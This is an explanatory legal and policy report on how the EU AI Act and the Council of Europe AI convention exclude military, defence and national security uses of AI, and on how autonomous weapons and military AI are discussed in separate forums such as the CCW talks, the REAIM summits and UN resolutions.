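# Military and National Security Exclusions in Civilian AI Law and Frontier AI Agreements

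## What the civilian rules leave out and where military AI is discussed instead

Several of the main laws and international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) do not cover its use by armed forces, and some also exclude intelligence and security services. Suppose a company in the European Union sells the same AI model to a hospital and a defence ministry. The hospital builds it into a tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and the ministry builds it into one that sorts drone footage and intercepted messages. The EU's AI Act classes the hospital's tool as high-risk, so the tool's provider has to manage its risks, document how it works and make human oversight possible. The Act does not cover the ministry's tool if it serves only military purposes.

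Governments discuss military AI in arms-control talks in Geneva, at a separate series of summits and in the UN General Assembly. The talks and declarations on AI in armed forces make up a military track, distinct from the civilian track of laws, treaties and summit agreements that leave out military use.

### Models, systems and national security

The AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model" to mean a model that can do many tasks and that developers can build into many products. An AI system is the usable product or service. It consists of one or more models plus whatever fits them to a purpose, such as an interface, instructions and a connection to patient records. The hospital and the ministry therefore run two systems on one model. The difference matters legally because the Act's military exclusion refers to systems, while some of the Act's duties fall on the makers of models.

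Frontier AI is at the top of this range. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, uses the term for general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of the day. The threshold rises as the technology improves, so a model that counted as frontier AI in 2023 no longer does in 2026.

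Models like these are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. They can also threaten peace and security without any military involvement. In the previous year's edition of the same chapter, Palayer and Bruun (2025) give the examples of a model that helps someone learn how to make a chemical or biological weapon and one that makes hacking easier for criminals.

National security is harder to define. It refers to a state's protection of its essential functions and basic interests. It is broader than defence because it includes intelligence work and counter-terrorism as well as the armed forces, but narrower than public security, which extends to everyday policing. Governments and courts dispute its boundaries, so the scope of a "national security" exclusion depends on whose definition applies.

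### The civilian track

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted the AI Act in 2024. It is binding in all 27 member states, and its duties take effect in stages. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties concerning "systemic risk", the potential for large-scale harm from such models. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 spells out these duties. Bruun and colleagues explain that, under the code, developers assess four risks by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

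The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. In May 2024 it adopted a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, after negotiations that also included non-members such as the United States, Canada and Japan. The convention is a treaty, so it binds only the states that ratify it.

The United Kingdom hosted the first summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the second took place in Seoul in May 2024. The governments' declarations from these meetings are political promises without legal force. In Seoul, AI companies also made voluntary commitments to develop internal procedures for finding and reducing severe risks from their most capable models. France and India hosted later summits under new names.

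The mandates of two UN initiatives on AI also cover only non-military uses. The General Assembly set the terms of both in August 2025. One is a 40-member scientific panel, and the other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting of governments and other interested groups.

### Three ways of leaving a subject out

An exclusion is any way an instrument leaves a subject out, whether by an express clause, a definition or silence. The instruments on the civilian track differ in which of these they use.

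The AI Act and the Council of Europe convention contain clauses that expressly exclude defence or national security from their scope, in whole or in part. These clauses limit what is excluded, so lawyers can argue about whether a particular system is covered by the exclusion.

The organisers of the Bletchley summit left out the use of AI by armed forces when they defined which risks it would address. They chose chiefly the misuse of frontier models and the loss of control over them. The resulting declaration has no military clause, so signatories cannot tell from the text alone whether a promise about frontier AI still applies when a model is put to military use.

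The form of an exclusion affects how easily governments could undo it. Changing an express clause requires an amendment or a new treaty, while changing a definition may require only a new summit host with a different agenda. In 2025, for example, France moved the summit series away from frontier risks and towards the benefits of AI, though not towards military use. An exclusion is even easier to undo when the text doesn't mention armed forces, because governments could start treating the text as covering them without amending it.

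### The military track

Most of the military track is based on international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, including which weapons and attacks are lawful. For instance, it forbids attacks on civilians and weapons whose effects nobody can direct at a military target. It applies to new technologies without a special treaty. The states in the Geneva talks have long agreed that it applies in full to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether it is enough.

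Those talks, the oldest part of the track, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 states parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. In 2013 they agreed to hold informal expert meetings on "lethal autonomous weapons systems", which took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The treaty's Fifth Review Conference then set up a formal group of governmental experts, according to the CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025).

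Support has grown in the group for rules in two tiers: a ban on autonomous weapons that no one could use in compliance with humanitarian law, and limits on all others. Which weapons belong in which tier is still disputed. From 2024 to 2026 the experts worked under a mandate to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that they adopted their report on 4 September 2026. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, went through the report's contents at a preparatory session for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements include a description of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law to them, a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce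 risk over a weapon's life cycle, and provisions on responsibility.

How far such elements should go beyond existing law remains unsettled. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, backed the draft as a basis for treaty negotiations. It also asked for two additions so that the text would do more than restate humanitarian law. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The second would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because other objects can stop being military targets, as when a bus that carried soldiers in the morning is back in ordinary use by the afternoon.

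The most common definition of an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The US Defense Department's definition is nearly the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. States have argued over single words in the definition for years. The experts' draft of December 2025, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), has "identify, select, and engage". India, Japan and Singapore were among those who wanted "identify" included because they feared the talks would otherwise extend to guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom thought the extra word might narrow the talks too much. China, Israel, Russia and the United States also insisted on the word "lethal", while most states preferred to drop it because keeping it might exempt weapons that only injure people or damage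 property.

Hours before the group adopted its report, the chair put on record how delegations should understand the description. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript of the session, the chair said, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," rather than the purpose for which someone designed it. A weapon that picks its own targets from within a category meets the description. The chair distinguished this from an attack on a specific group of targets, such as a formation that the attacking personnel have themselves identified.

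The AI Act excludes systems that have a military purpose, while the Geneva description covers only systems that engage targets, so a system can fall outside both. The ministry's tool for sorting footage does, because its purpose is military and it does not engage targets.

Newer forums deal with tools of that sort, which belong to a class that specialists call AI-enabled decision support systems. These systems help people with targeting, planning and intelligence analysis. Palayer and Bruun write that the debate widened in 2023 from autonomous weapons to these other uses, and they cite reported uses in Gaza and Ukraine as one reason it is urgent.

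The Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023, and South Korea held the second in Seoul in September 2024 with four co-hosts. The Seoul summit produced a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" with 20 actions on AI and international security, responsible military use and future governance. Companies, researchers and civil society groups attend the summits alongside governments, and no treaty limits the agenda to weapons.

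The UN General Assembly has adopted two series of non-binding resolutions, one on autonomous weapons, led by Austria since 2023, and one on AI in the military domain, led by the Netherlands and South Korea since 2024. The Austrian-led series resulted in two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, where delegates could raise matters mostly left out of the Geneva talks, such as police use of autonomous weapons and their spread to armed groups. In the first resolution of the other series, the Assembly asked the UN secretary-general to collect views on military AI other than autonomous weapons. Only 31 states sent submissions, compared with 73 for a similar exercise on autonomous weapons a year earlier, and Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have more developed positions on autonomous weapons than on other military AI. In the second resolution, adopted in December 2025, the Assembly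 scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026.

### Timeline, 2013 to 2026

Talks on autonomous weapons began ten years before the first summit on frontier AI. Governments worked on both subjects in November 2023, when the Bletchley summit, a US-led declaration on military AI and a new CCW mandate all fell within 17 days.

| Date | Civilian track | Military track |
|---|---|---|
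| November 2013 | | CCW states agree to hold expert meetings on lethal autonomous weapons |
| May 2014 | | First expert meeting in Geneva |
| December 2016 | | CCW states set up the group of governmental experts |
| February 2023 | | First REAIM summit, The Hague |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy; three-year mandate for the CCW experts |
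| December 2023 | | First General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons |
| May–June 2024 | Council of Europe adopts its convention; Seoul AI summit; EU adopts the AI Act | |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention opens for signature | Second REAIM summit, Seoul |
| December 2024 | | First General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | |
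| August 2025 | AI Act duties for general-purpose models begin to apply; General Assembly settles terms for its scientific panel and Global Dialogue | |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India | Third REAIM summit, five months after its original date |
| September 2026 | | CCW experts adopt their report |
| November 2026 | | CCW states agree on two years of work towards an instrument |

The last entry came after five days of talks that ran into overtime. Some countries would not accept the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). In December 2026 that work was still to come, and no treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons.

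### The question

Bruun and colleagues find "a clear separation" within the UN between the governance of military AI and that of civilian AI. The exclusions of 2023 and 2024 cannot have created the talks on weapons norms, which were already ten years old, but they may have kept later work on frontier models out of those talks.

Researchers take three positions on governing military AI separately from civilian AI. Some hold that separation is right because military AI needs its own forums and body of law. Others hold that it leaves serious risks from the military use of frontier models without adequate rules. A third view is that the two tracks already overlap because they share models, companies, governments and risks.

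## How the EU AI Act excludes military and national security AI

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes military and national security AI. Its three subparagraphs cover the powers of member states, AI systems sold or used in the EU, and AI systems abroad whose results reach the EU. Recital 24, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles, gives the reasons for the exclusion and the rules for systems with both military and civilian uses. Courts use recitals to interpret EU law, but a recital cannot override an article, so the rules on mixed uses have less legal force than the exclusion itself.

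### The three parts of Article 2(3)

Under the first subparagraph, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law and does not affect member states' powers over national security. The EU has only the powers its treaties give it, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the subparagraph mostly restates a limit the Act would have had anyway. It adds that a state keeps these powers "regardless of the type of entity" it entrusts with the work, which could be a private contractor that runs surveillance for an intelligence service.

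The second subparagraph contains the main exclusion, which says that the Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far as" their placing on the market, putting into service or use is "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain the three terms. Placing on the market means the first commercial supply of a system in the EU, whether paid or free. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, including when a ministry builds a tool for itself. Use means any use after that. A system's purpose can differ at each stage, so it may be exempt when a company sells it and lose the exemption later.

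The exclusion depends on what an AI system is used for, regardless of who uses it. If an army uses a face-matching system to find missing people after a flood, the Act applies because the purpose is humanitarian. A private security company doing intelligence work for the state can be exempt. The duties on makers of general-purpose models are separate.

Normally the Act covers foreign companies if the output of their systems is intended for use in the EU. Recital 22 of the Council's final text presents this as a way to prevent companies from avoiding the Act by running a system abroad. The third subparagraph makes an exception where the output serves exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. Suppose a US company analyses satellite photographs on its own servers in Virginia and sends a European defence ministry a list of vehicle positions. The company never offers the system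 in the EU and the ministry uses the list for defence, so neither has duties under the Act. If the ministry instead logged in to the system over the internet, the company would be supplying the system in the EU, because the Commission counts cloud access as supply. The sale would still be exempt, but under the main exclusion.

### The reasons in Recital 24

Recital 24 justifies the defence and national security exclusions separately, although it relies on Article 4(2) for both. For defence, it adds that public international law governs the defence policies of the member states and the EU, and is therefore "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and other military activities. In practice, the relevant public international law is mainly international humanitarian law.

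For national security, the recital instead cites the operational needs of security work and the national rules that apply to it. This argument is about who has the power to make rules, and it doesn't depend on those rules being good or on every country having them.

Most of humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so a critic of the defence argument could object that it leaves peacetime uses largely uncovered, such as an army's surveillance around its own bases. That objection would not apply to the argument from national competence, which rests on the treaties. The defence argument matters more for the question of separate tracks, because it means that EU lawmakers left military AI out partly in the belief that another body of law already covered it.

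### How the wording changed between 2021 and 2024

The exclusion began as a single sentence in April 2021, when the Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to exempt AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". The proposed exclusion did not mention national security. ECNL, a non-profit law centre, quoted the sentence and proposed an amendment to it in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022). The Commission's recital was narrower, limiting the exclusion to uses that fell exclusively under the EU's Common Foreign and Security Policy, the framework through which member states act together abroad.

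The member states added the national security exclusion. Slovenia, which chaired the Council's meetings in the second half of 2021, received written comments from 18 governments and circulated a new draft on 29 November. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021) lists an "explicit reference to the exclusion of national security" as the main change to the Act's scope and justifies it by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. The draft also removed the reference to the Common Foreign and Security Policy and introduced the argument about public international law.

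The Commission's sentence could also have left a system developed exclusively for an army exempt after the police started using it. Slovenia's recital brought such a system under the Act as soon as someone used it for a non-military purpose.

The governments widened the exclusion in the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), the negotiating position their ministers adopted on 6 December. They added defence, dropped the word "exclusively" and extended the exclusion to every type of entity, including private companies. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* attributes the exemptions to the wishes of "a number of Member States", without naming them.

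Parliament's amendments of June 2023 kept the Commission's wording of Article 2(3), which excluded only military AI (European Parliament, 2024). Under that wording, AI for national security would have been exempt only as far as the EU treaties required. Parliament adopted the amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

Negotiators reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023, which Parliament approved in March 2024 and the Council in May, according to European Sources Online. The governments got most of what they wanted on this clause. The exclusion still covered national security, defence and private entities, but the word "exclusively" returned to the text. It is hard to tell what Parliament received in exchange because these negotiations take place behind closed doors. Recital 24 still opens with the Council's broader wording, without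 "exclusively", and the Commission now uses the rest of the recital to interpret the word.

The final text exempts more than the Commission's 2021 proposal did. It adds national security, and it also exempts an army's use of a civilian product. Under the proposal, that use would probably have remained subject to the Act, because the product was neither developed nor used exclusively for military purposes.

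### One image-recognition system, four situations

Suppose a company makes a system that identifies people in camera images by comparing their faces with a database. Under the Act, this is remote biometric identification, and such systems are classed as high-risk. The company is the "provider", because it develops the system and supplies it under its own name. The organisations that use the system are "deployers".

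| Situation | Company's duties | Army's duties | Other users' duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The company sells only to an army | None | None | No other users |
| (b) The company sells to an army and to border police | All provider duties for a high-risk system | None for military use | Border police have deployer duties |
| (c) The company builds the system for an army, which lends it to the police for a month | None at the time of sale; possibly a duty to help the police later | None for military use | Police must ensure that the system complies |
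| (d) The company sells to civilian customers, and an army later uses the system | All provider duties | None for military use | Civilian customers have deployer duties |

In situation (a) the purpose is exclusively military, even if the army hires a contractor to operate the system. But the Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so a brochure offering the same product to airports would be evidence against the exemption.

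Situation (b) is close to an example in the Commission's guidelines, where a company offers an identification system for both law enforcement and national security. Under Recital 24, a system with both exempt and non-exempt purposes falls under the Act. The company therefore has the same duties as the provider of a high-risk hospital tool, including meeting accuracy standards. The border police must follow the instructions for use and oversee the system while using it. The army has no duties under the Act when it uses the system for military purposes, although the system it receives meets the Act's requirements.

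Guarding a border does not make police a national security body. The European Commission treats even Frontex, the EU's border agency, as subject to the Act. With a few exceptions, the Act bans police from using real-time face recognition in publicly accessible spaces. Recital 19 does not count border control areas as publicly accessible, so the ban would not apply at passport desks, although it could apply in the square outside.

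Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), expects that companies in this position will have to build two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. The Act does not require this, because one compliant version could serve both customers. A company would have a reason to build a second version if compliance made the product more expensive or less useful to the army. If it sold that version only to the army, the sale would fall under situation (a).

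In situation (c), the length of the loan makes no difference because Recital 24 covers using a military system for other purposes "temporarily or permanently". The recital makes the user responsible for compliance, and the Commission adds that the user must check compliance before starting. This is a heavy burden for a one-month loan, since the police did not build the system and may not have its documentation or know how the company tested it.

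Article 25 may also help them. Under it, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose and thereby makes it high-risk becomes its provider. Since the Act was amended in 2026, the original provider has had to give the new one technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, and a defence company could easily write that into its contracts. It is also uncertain whether the duty applies to a company whose original sale was outside the Act. The army can resume military use after the month without any new duties.

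In situation (d), the company already had to comply because it sold to civilians. The army's use is exempt even if the army does not modify the system. The words "in so far" in Article 2(3) limit the exemption to that use, although one sentence in Recital 24 could suggest that the whole system leaves the Act once an army uses it. Without this limit, a company could escape its duties to all its civilian customers by finding one military customer. The European Commission's public summary, *Scope and objectives*, describes the exemption as covering systems "exclusively designed for" military, defence or national security purposes. That wording would not exempt the army's use in situation (d), where the company designed the system for civilians, and it is closer to the 2021 proposal than to the law.

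### National security and public security

The police have duties in these examples because the Act covers law enforcement and public security. An intelligence service that used the same cameras to look for terrorists could be exempt. The distinction between national and public security comes from *La Quadrature du Net*, an October 2020 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court.

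The case concerned French and Belgian laws that required telecommunications companies to keep data about all their customers' communications. It is named after a French digital rights group that challenged the French rules. The Court defined national security as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, which includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country. The Commission uses this definition in its guidelines and notes that road safety and the administration of justice fall outside it.

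Public security is defined in a confusingly similar way to national security. Vogiatzoglou cites an EU regulation that defines a threat to public security as a genuine and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, such as the functioning of institutions or the survival of the population. Terrorism and cyberattacks, on which the EU already has laws, can fall under either national or public security.

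The Court distinguished national security from public security by the nature and seriousness of the threat and the specific circumstances behind it. The general and permanent risk of tensions, disturbances and serious crime is a matter of public security, even when the disturbances are grave. Vogiatzoglou sees the distinction as partly one of time, because a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while a threat to public security is a constant background risk.

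Suppose an intelligence service learns of a planned attack on a railway station and connects the station's cameras to a face-matching system. The attack never happens, but the service leaves the system running in case someone else tries. A year later, the police begin using it to find people wanted for robbery. The first week of use looks like national security, and the search for robbers is clearly law enforcement. The months in between are hard to classify because the Court's test has no time limit. A company selling the system has less information, because it must decide whether its product is exempt before the customer uses it.

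Governments may be tempted to resolve such doubts in their own favour. Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a precedent for broad national security claims that keep out EU oversight, and campaigners fear similar claims in border management. The Court limited such claims in *Privacy International*, decided on the same day as *La Quadrature du Net*. It held that member states define their own essential security interests but cannot make EU law inapplicable just by taking a measure to protect national security. The Commission's guidelines quote the ruling where they explain the exclusion.

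### Whether the exclusion conflicts with the 2020 ruling

Vogiatzoglou's main objection to Article 2(3) also rests on *La Quadrature du Net*. The Court held that national law governs a state's own interception of communications. But if the state makes private companies keep or hand over data in a field that EU law covers, EU law applies, even if the purpose is national security.

Vogiatzoglou infers that a national security exception can cover only purely governmental activity. Article 2(3) is broader because it also covers private firms. Vogiatzoglou then argues that the Court's case law is part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above ordinary legislation such as the AI Act, so a future ruling could limit the exclusion to purely governmental activity.

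The sequence of events suggests that governments were trying to get around the ruling. In 2021 they sought a nearly identical exclusion, covering both public and private bodies, in a proposed regulation on privacy in electronic communications. The EU never adopted that regulation, but the wording reappeared in the AI Act.

The best reply is that the Court was interpreting an existing law, the 2002 directive on privacy in electronic communications, and did not hold that every EU law must cover private firms working on national security. The legislature set the AI Act's limits itself, and no treaty article obliges it to regulate AI for intelligence services. A government that buys an exempt system is therefore not setting aside an EU rule in the name of national security, because the rule never applied to the system. The European Commission's guidelines are consistent with this reply, though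 they do not discuss the objection. They say that a system's purpose determines whether it is exempt, and that private operators may benefit from the exclusion if a member state has entrusted them with the task.

The reply is convincing on whether the exclusion is valid, but less so on how widely it applies. The Court has long interpreted security exceptions strictly. It could narrow the exclusion without striking it down, for example by ruling that a company is not supplying a system "exclusively" for national security if the company also uses the intelligence service's data to improve a commercial product.

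In December 2024 Vogiatzoglou wrote that the Commission and national authorities would have to police the exclusion until a case reached the Court. The Court does not appear to have ruled on Article 2(3) since.

### Data protection law outside the Act

A system that is exempt from the AI Act may still have to comply with EU data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation and the directive on police data also exclude national security, but Vogiatzoglou argues that the 2020 ruling limits those exclusions. EU data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights both apply if private companies or police forces first collected the personal data that an intelligence service feeds into its system.

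This may be too broad. The Court considered what companies do with data, including handing it to the state, so its reasoning more clearly supports applying EU law to a phone company that passes on customer records than to an intelligence service that later analyses them on its own computers.

Data protection law only partly substitutes for the AI Act, even where it applies. It requires a legal basis for using personal data and limits how long an organisation may keep it, but it lacks the Act's detailed product requirements, such as technical documentation for the whole system. It does not apply to a system that handles no personal data, such as one that recognises tanks in satellite photographs.

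Vogiatzoglou nevertheless expects the exclusion to matter less in practice than on paper, because security agencies may lack the money and skills to build AI without industry, and companies may find it unprofitable to make products only for national security. This argument is more plausible for intelligence services than for armed forces, which have long bought from companies that specialise in military equipment.

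### The 2026 amendments and the current dates

The Commission's guidelines cover the practices that the Act bans, and they are not binding. Only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Parliament and Council of the EU left the exclusion in Article 2(3) unchanged when they adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in July 2026. The regulation amended other parts of Article 2, including the paragraph on data protection, and added a paragraph to reduce duplication with product safety laws.

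The amendments did delay most duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules.

The bans have an earlier timetable. Eight of them, including the one on real-time face recognition by police, took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. A ninth takes effect in December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

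In December 2026, the company that sells to both an army and border police does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements, and police who borrow the army's system do not yet have to make it comply. The police are already barred from using the system live in a public square, except in cases such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, but the Act would not stop an intelligence service from using it there for national security. For a face-recognition system, the exclusion currently matters mostly because it exempts military and national security uses from the Act's bans. From December 2027, it will also exempt them from many more duties.

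## How the Council of Europe convention excludes defence and national security

Like the AI Act, the Council of Europe's AI convention has exclusions for national security and defence, but the two exclusions differ from each other. Under Article 3(2), a country that joins is "not required" to apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests. Article 3(4) excludes matters relating to national defence entirely. Commentators often treat the two as a single exemption.

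The convention places duties on its parties, the states and organisations that join it, whereas most duties in the AI Act fall on the companies and public bodies that make or use AI. Parties must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. They must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on those authorities' behalf. For all other companies, a party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it has chosen.

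### Three exclusions in one article

The national security exclusion is optional, so a party could apply the convention to its intelligence service. A party that uses the exclusion can apply it to any type of entity, including a contractor that analyses intercepted messages for the service.

Parties have no such option for defence. A government can still hold its army to the convention's standards, and Babická and Giacomin, in *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, recommend that governments do so as far as possible. But the government would be acting under its own law, so the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of governments that follows up on the convention, would have no obvious basis for asking about this.

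A military intelligence agency rarely needs to know which exclusion it falls under, because it has no duties under either. The limits of the defence exclusion matter more when armies do civilian work, such as searching for missing people after a flood. The AI Act covers this work. The convention does too unless disaster relief is a matter relating to national defence, which it probably isn't, though the text gives no examples.

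The third exclusion, in Article 3(3), covers research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It applies to university laboratories as well as security agencies, and a system developed under it must in principle comply with the convention once people can use it.

### The 1949 origin of the defence exclusion

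According to paragraph 36 of the Explanatory Report published with the convention (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters took the defence exclusion from the organisation's Statute, its founding treaty of 1949. Article 1(d) of the Statute puts "matters relating to national defence" outside the scope of the Council of Europe. According to the same paragraph of the report, international law still covers AI in national defence.

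This justification differs from the AI Act's, which rests partly on public international law. The convention's drafters relied on a limit to the Council of Europe's work, and they did not have to decide which rules suit armed forces best.

It is less clear that the Statute made the exclusion necessary. Babická and Giacomin, who work for the International Commission of Jurists, accept that military spending, weapons, alliances and the conduct of operations are outside the Council of Europe's powers, but argue that human rights are within them even in wartime. They cite Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which lets governments suspend some rights during a war. Governments would not need that permission if the European Convention did not apply in wartime.

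The drafting history gives this argument some support. The committee chair's draft of July 2023 had no defence exclusion, so the chair cannot have thought an express clause was necessary. But the chair may have assumed that the Statute would keep defence out of the convention anyway.

### What continues to apply to national security

Paragraph 32 of the Explanatory Report lists the obligations that remain when a party uses the national security exclusion. These include obligations under human rights treaties. It names the European Convention on Human Rights, the American Convention on Human Rights, and the UN covenants on civil and political rights and on economic, social and cultural rights. Where these treaties apply, a security measure that interferes with a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Security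 activities must also respect the party's democratic institutions.

Under the same paragraph, the exclusion applies only "if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security. If an intelligence service uses a crowd-monitoring system to look for terrorists and a city's transport authority uses the same system to prevent overcrowding on platforms, the convention still covers the transport authority's use. It also covers ordinary police work, including work against threats to public security, as long as national security is not at stake.

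That last condition is open to wide interpretation because paragraph 32 does not define national security. A police investigation into a suspected bomb plot could move outside the convention, but the paragraph does not show when this would happen. EU lawyers can use the definition from *La Quadrature du Net*, but that judgment does not bind the many signatories outside the EU, and the convention has no court of its own.

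The Explanatory Report states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention, although it may help people understand it. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) nevertheless treats it as an important source for interpreting the obligations, as lawyers do with the explanatory reports to other Council of Europe treaties. The report's status makes little difference to the human rights treaties, which bind the states that have ratified them regardless. It matters more for mixed-use systems and police work. If a government claimed that almost anything its police did was "related to" national security, the main text contradicting that claim would be the report, which is not binding.

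### How the security wording changed between 2022 and 2024

National security was initially within the convention's scope. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022) excluded defence but mentioned national security only as a reason for restricting certain procedural rights, such as the right to human review of a decision made with AI. Any restriction had to be provided for by law, necessary and proportionate. An intelligence service would therefore have been subject to the convention, and its government would have had to justify any restriction of those rights.

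The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023), from January 2023, kept this structure. It excluded defence and allowed restrictions on procedural rights for any "legitimate public interest" without naming national security.

The chair's July draft, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), excluded neither defence nor national security. Parties could make exceptions to the convention's principles for security and defence only where their domestic law and international obligations already permitted them. The committee had not yet discussed these provisions, so they show what the chair thought possible rather than what governments had accepted.

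By December the governments had four versions of a national security clause in front of them, in a draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on the 18th of that month:

- Under two similar versions, a party would not have to apply the convention to AI that protects its "essential national security interests". Both mentioned foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence, one of them in square brackets because governments had not agreed on the words.
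- Another version would have preserved a party's ability to take whatever security measures "it determines are necessary", consistent with its obligations under international law.
- The narrowest version would have let a party restrict the application of particular provisions, and only where this was necessary to protect essential interests.

A separate proposal excluded AI used for national defence.

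The final text of May 2024 follows the first pair of versions, but its wording is looser. It drops the word "essential", so a party can rely on lesser security interests. It also no longer requires an activity to protect those interests, only to be "related to" their protection.

The wording on human rights also changed. In the first pair of versions, a party could exclude its security activities "if" it conducted them in line with international law, including human rights law. In the final text, the exclusion applies "with the understanding that" it does so, a phrase that also appears in the summary in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025). "If" would have made compliance a condition, so a government whose surveillance violated human rights law would have lost the exclusion, and the AI convention's own duties would have applied to that surveillance.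 "With the understanding that" sounds more like an assumption the parties make about one another. A lawyer could still argue that it is a condition, but that would be harder than under the earlier wording.

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, which consists of members of national parliaments, tried to narrow the exclusion. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain*, the Assembly proposed to limit states' ability to restrict the convention for national security reasons and to ensure that security activities comply with human rights law. The member governments kept the exclusion when they adopted the convention on 17 May 2024.

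### Who pressed for the exclusion

Public records don't show which governments asked for the final wording. Stoyanova found nothing about individual states' positions in the published documents of the committee's plenary sessions, and the drafting group met confidentially. Statewatch published a compilation of comments from September 2022 that includes submissions from some states, but they concern the first draft and were made more than a year before the four versions appeared.

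In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) concludes from interviews that the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations. The United States wanted a flexible text that many countries could join, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported it. Their main concern was to avoid direct regulation of private companies. Hoxtell counts the national security exclusion among the key compromises, but this is weaker evidence than a record of who proposed it.

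Babická and Giacomin write that the European Commission lobbied for an explicit exclusion of AI developed exclusively for national security and defence, to align the convention with the AI Act. This is plausible because the EU's governments had authorised the Commission in November 2022 to negotiate in a way that protected the integrity of EU law. But the final text does not contain the word "exclusively", so the exclusion is wider than the one the Commission reportedly requested, presumably because other governments wanted it to be.

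### The objection from the Conference of INGOs

Civil society groups opposed the exclusions during negotiations. In a joint statement published in July 2023 by the Swiss digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), they asked negotiators not to exempt AI for national defence or national security. The Conference of INGOs (CINGO), which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, made a legal argument against the security exclusion, and ECNL lists seven other observer organisations that endorsed it.

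CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* uses the European Convention on Human Rights as its standard. All 46 Council of Europe member states have ratified it, and it has no general exemption for national security. A government can cite national security to limit certain rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression, but the limit must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights allows national authorities some discretion in judging necessity and proportionality, but CINGO cites the Court's 1976 judgment in *Handyside v. United Kingdom* to show that this discretion is not a blanket exception.

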